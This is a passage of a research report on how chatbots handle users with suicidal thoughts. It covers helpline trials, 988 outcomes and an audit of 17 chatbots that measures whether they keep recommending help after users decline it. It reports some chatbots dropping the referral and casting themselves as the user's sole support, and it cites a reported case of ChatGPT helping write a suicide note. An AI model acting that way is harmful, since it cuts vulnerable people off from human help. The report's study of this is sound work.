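About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the website of 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. Some 70% score high, yet fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial that did not rely on participants' memory. The trial recruited visitors with severe suicidal thoughts who did not expect to contact the helpline.

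Everyone in the trial said what was keeping them from seeking help. Half then read a message tailored to their answer, with quotations from counsellors and someone who had sought help. The other half read the website's general advice. At the end, each person had to choose between a button marked "exit" and one that led to the helpline.

| | Koko | Dutch helpline |
|---|---|---|
| People randomised and at risk | 1,580 | 1,222 |
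| Share with a result in the main analysis | 41% | 63% |
| What counted as a success | Saying later that they had tried a service | Clicking the link to the helpline |
| Successes with tailored messages | 48.9% | 33.1% |
| Successes without them | 39.8% | 35.7% |

The tailored messages did not increase clicks. The upper end of the confidence interval was a gain of about four percentage points, well below the nine that Koko users reported. People who read the messages did rate themselves more likely to contact the helpline in the future, at 2.78 out of 5 compared with 2.55. Some may have called later, but the helpline's anonymity made this impossible to trace. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of contact, since a person can open the page and leave.

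The two trials may be less contradictory than they look. In the Dutch trial, both groups had to think about what was stopping them and only the messages differed, whereas on Koko only one group had to think about it. If being asked helps, the effect would appear in the Koko comparison but not in the Dutch one. About a third of the participants in each Dutch group clicked through, although none had expected to, while fewer than one in ten ordinary visitors go on to the contact page. The question may have made the difference, or the final screen may have, since it put the helpline one click away. The participants had also volunteered for research, so they may have been more open to help than most visitors.

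*Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule-based tool that addresses people's reasons for avoiding services such as 988 as soon as they report suicidal thoughts. Ajmani and colleagues cite evidence that referrals from search engines do little to increase helpline use. No comparable click figures seem to be public for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, although their makers could easily count how often users open the crisis links these products display.

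### Whether the contact helps

People who reach a crisis line mostly value it. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) describes US government researchers' interviews with 437 adults who had used 988. About 98% said it had helped, and 88% said the call had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. Two-thirds had worked with a counsellor on a plan for future crises. However, people who hung up in frustration may have been less willing to be interviewed, and callers can't know for certain what they would have done without the call.

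*Young adult suicide rate down 11% over 2.5 years* (Shastri, 2026) reports a JAMA study of death records for Americans aged 15 to 23. From the launch of the 988 crisis line in July 2022 to the end of 2024, nearly 4,400 fewer of them died by suicide than the researchers had projected. The line is a plausible cause, but other changes in those years could also have lowered the number.

Neither source shows whether people benefit when a chatbot persuades them to call. Most callers presumably wanted to talk to someone, whereas a person who gives in after the fifth suggestion may hang up quickly. Reluctant callers may also be in more danger and have more to gain. When discussing Ash, Insel doubted that displaying a hotline helps. His doubt is therefore compatible with good evidence that calling one does.

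### What chatbots do when a user says no

When someone mentions suicide plainly, chatbots now almost always recommend outside help in their first reply. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of them, and nearly all of those replies named a specific service.

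That is much better than the result of another recent test. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reports Scale AI's finding that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised distress but gave no referral in 35% of test conversations. This appears to be the research that Nix reported. Voss writes that the failures were most common in longer conversations, where the models offered sympathy instead of a referral. The simulated users in the September audit stated their suicidal thoughts in the opening message, which is probably the easiest case.

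The audit mainly examined whether chatbots kept recommending outside help after a user declined it. Each simulated user opened with one of 15 statements that clinicians had adapted from a standard scale of suicide risk, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act that day. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined with a line such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." If the reply still included a referral, the user declined again, up to ten times. Nepal and colleagues define persistence as the number of refusals after which a chatbot was still recommending help. The user then changed the subject to medieval history, which showed whether the chatbot would return to the referral on its own.

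Claude Opus 5.5 was the least persistent chatbot, with an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most persistent, with 9.94. Eight chatbots dropped the referral at the first refusal at least half the time. The table lists results for six chatbots, from most to least persistent.

| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Asked about safety after a refusal | Asked what stood in the way | Returned to the referral after the change of subject |
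|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 97% | 2% | 89% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0% | 98% | 1% | 34% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 84% | 2% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 76% |

(The safety and barrier columns are shares of replies, and the other two are shares of conversations.)

Ranking these chatbots only by how persistently they recommended help would be misleading. Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly ever stopped recommending it, but almost never asked whether the person was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral at once, but it asked about safety in every reply to a refusal and returned to the referral in three-quarters of conversations after the subject changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro also asked about safety in most of its replies, but almost never raised outside help again. Of the six chatbots, GPT-5.6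 Luna came closest to both asking about safety and continuing to raise outside help.

The figures for the least persistent chatbots also rest on less evidence. The script moved on to medieval history as soon as a reply left out the referral, so Claude Opus 5.5 usually answered only one refusal. The persistence score could not show whether it would have returned to the referral two messages later.

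The chatbots rarely asked why the user was refusing help. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, 173 (2.0%) asked what stood in the way. GLM 5.3 asked most often, in about one reply in eight. Jaroszewski and colleagues built their whole intervention around that question, and the question may have been the part that worked.

Chatbots that stopped suggesting human help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support. Across the 17 chatbots, the rank correlation between persisting with referrals and presenting themselves this way was −0.80, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. When a user turned down crisis lines, Claude Opus 5 replied, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." The same message checked whether the user was safe but no longer mentioned anyone else who could help.

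When the danger was more serious, the chatbots responded mainly by being more persistent about the referral. They kept recommending human help through an average of 4.3 refusals after a user stated an intention to act, compared with 3.0 after a passive wish to be dead. They returned to the referral after the change of subject in 68% of the more serious conversations and 40% of the less serious ones.

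### Newer versions and the limits of the script

Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and in every case the newer version was less persistent in recommending help. The drop was tiny for the two Claude models, which were not very persistent to begin with, and small for Gemini Flash. Persistence fell by about half in OpenAI's two models. GPT-5.6 Luna still recommended help after ten refusals in 66% of conversations, while its successor, GPT-6 Luna, did so in 21%.

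The researchers can't say why. Developers may have responded to complaints that chatbots lecture people and keep repeating phone numbers. GPT-6 Luna asked about safety in 99% of its replies to a refusal, so the newer models did not simply begin to ignore safety. The audit did not test whether repeating a referral helps, so it can't show whether the change is for the worse. It measured only whether chatbots showed a referral, and involved no real people who could accept one.

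The script also limits what the results can show. The simulated user had no age, history or circumstances, and declined in the same words and order each time. A real person might hesitate, explain or give in. If a chatbot asked what was putting the user off, the script sent the next refusal instead of an answer, so the chatbot could not respond to the user's reasons. One researcher checked the automated coding of 100 replies and agreed with about 91% of its judgements.

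Like Stamatis and colleagues, the researchers tested the models without the protections in their apps, including "ChatGPT's default model". An app could keep a helpline on the screen in a banner while the model talks about something else, so dropping the referral from the text would matter less. The apps may also do worse than the models alone, for example if a developer's instructions to be warm encourage the model to present itself as a friend.

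### How persistent a chatbot should be

Suppose the assistant refers the job applicant who wrote that they want to die to 988, and the applicant replies that they would rather keep talking to the assistant. Repeating the number until the applicant calls it or leaves would be risky, and so would dropping the subject and keeping them company.

There are good reasons for a chatbot not to accept the first refusal. Turning down help is common among people with suicidal thoughts, and clinicians call this help negation. Nepal and colleagues note that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help, so a chatbot that gives up easily may give up on those in most danger. Many Koko users who had not expected to use a crisis service reported doing so within hours.

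But repetition can drive people away. The respondent who was repeatedly told about helplines became more distressed and didn't call one. If the applicant closes the app, they may have nobody to talk to that night. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that a chatbot may do harm by effectively abandoning someone in a crisis when it could help. Repeating a referral is also an easy way for a company to show that it followed the rules, whether or not the referral helps the user.

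If a chatbot never presses users to tell another person about their suicidal thoughts, they may tell no one else. The woman in the case that NPR described told ChatGPT about hers but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Speaking of Suicide (2025), a website about suicide prevention, quotes her mother's account that ChatGPT advised her daughter to make a safety plan, get professional help and confide in people she loved, but also helped her write a suicide note. The daughter used an older version, in 2024, and one death can't show how often this happens. But she already had a therapist, so another suggestion to find one would have been useless. It would have been more useful to ask what kept her from telling her therapist.

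Counting referrals is therefore a poor way to decide how persistent to be. A chatbot can keep bringing up human help without repeating itself, and can continue the conversation in between. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a method called "question, persuade, refer", which crisis services teach to ordinary people. The helper asks directly about suicide, tries to persuade the person to accept help, and then connects them with it. Chatbots in the audit usually asked and referred, but mostly didn't try to persuade.

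Ajmani and colleagues similarly propose a "bridge conversation", in which the chatbot helps the user work out whom to contact and what to say. It might ask the applicant what puts them off calling. If they fear the police, it could explain how rarely police get involved and offer a text line, but it should say that the risk isn't zero. If they don't want to burden a friend, it could help them write a short message, much as it was already helping with the cover letter. A clinician whom Tang and colleagues interviewed suggested asking the person to choose between two services, to remind them that they are still in control.

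How hard a chatbot pushes someone towards human help should also depend on the danger. Someone who sometimes wishes they could sleep and not wake up may need a patient conversation over several days. Someone who says they will act tonight needs another person with them, and the chatbot should keep saying so even if this annoys them. The audit suggests that chatbots already push harder when the danger is greater, but only slightly.

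No study has tested how any of this affects whether people get help. Researchers could do so without denying anyone a referral by giving every user the crisis line, then randomly assigning chatbots to repeat it, ask about reasons, or return to it later. A crisis service could provide a different link or number for each version, which would let it count contacts without identifying callers. Researchers could also send a message the next day to ask how the person was. Contacts alone would not be enough to judge the result, because a version that produced more calls might also make more people leave the conversation and stop confiding in the chatbot.

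### From a general assistant to a specialist chatbot

These studies all concern referral to people or crisis services. None followed users whom a general assistant had referred to a specialist chatbot. The central assumption in the case for specialists, that vulnerable users will move to one and be better off, therefore appears untested.

The closest comparison comes from the social network Tumblr. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* describes how people who searched for any of more than 1,300 mental health terms, including slang and deliberate misspellings, saw links to crisis lines and other resources. Koko's chatbot also sent them a direct message inviting them to type "hi" to start a short self-help exercise. Ajmani and colleagues report that an intervention of this kind reduced self-hatred. But someone an AI model refers to human help has to leave a conversation in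 which they have already explained everything, while Tumblr's users were searching a website and got the chatbot's message inside an app they were already using.

People might accept a specialist chatbot more readily than a crisis line. In most cases it wouldn't call the police, and it would let them chat, which would address the two most common objections that Koko users gave. They also wouldn't have to worry about burdening anyone. But they would have to start again with an unfamiliar chatbot, and the complaints about ChatGPT's model switching suggest that some users would resent even a small change. A general assistant that has become someone's main support may be especially hard to leave. Staffed handoffs in schools avoid part of this problem because an adult makes the contact, but an adult can't talk to another chatbot on the user's behalf.

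Between 16% and 49% of flagged Koko users reported using a crisis service, depending on their group and how non-replies are counted. At those rates, if a detector caught 90% of people at risk, only about 15 to 44 of every 100 at-risk people would reach the service, as a rough estimate. The share for a specialist chatbot could be higher or lower, and no published figure narrows the range.

A company that offers both a specialist and a general assistant could test whether users accept a referral to the specialist. It could show a random half of consenting users at risk a link to the specialist, with the option to take a summary of the conversation along, and leave the other half with the general assistant and its usual crisis resources. It would then count how many people opened the link, wrote a first message and were still using the specialist a week later. To measure benefit, it should compare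 everyone who was offered the link with everyone who wasn't. Comparing only the people who moved with those who stayed would make the specialist look more effective than it is if the most motivated users were the ones who moved. The trial should also track what happens to those who decline, since they will go on talking to the general assistant.
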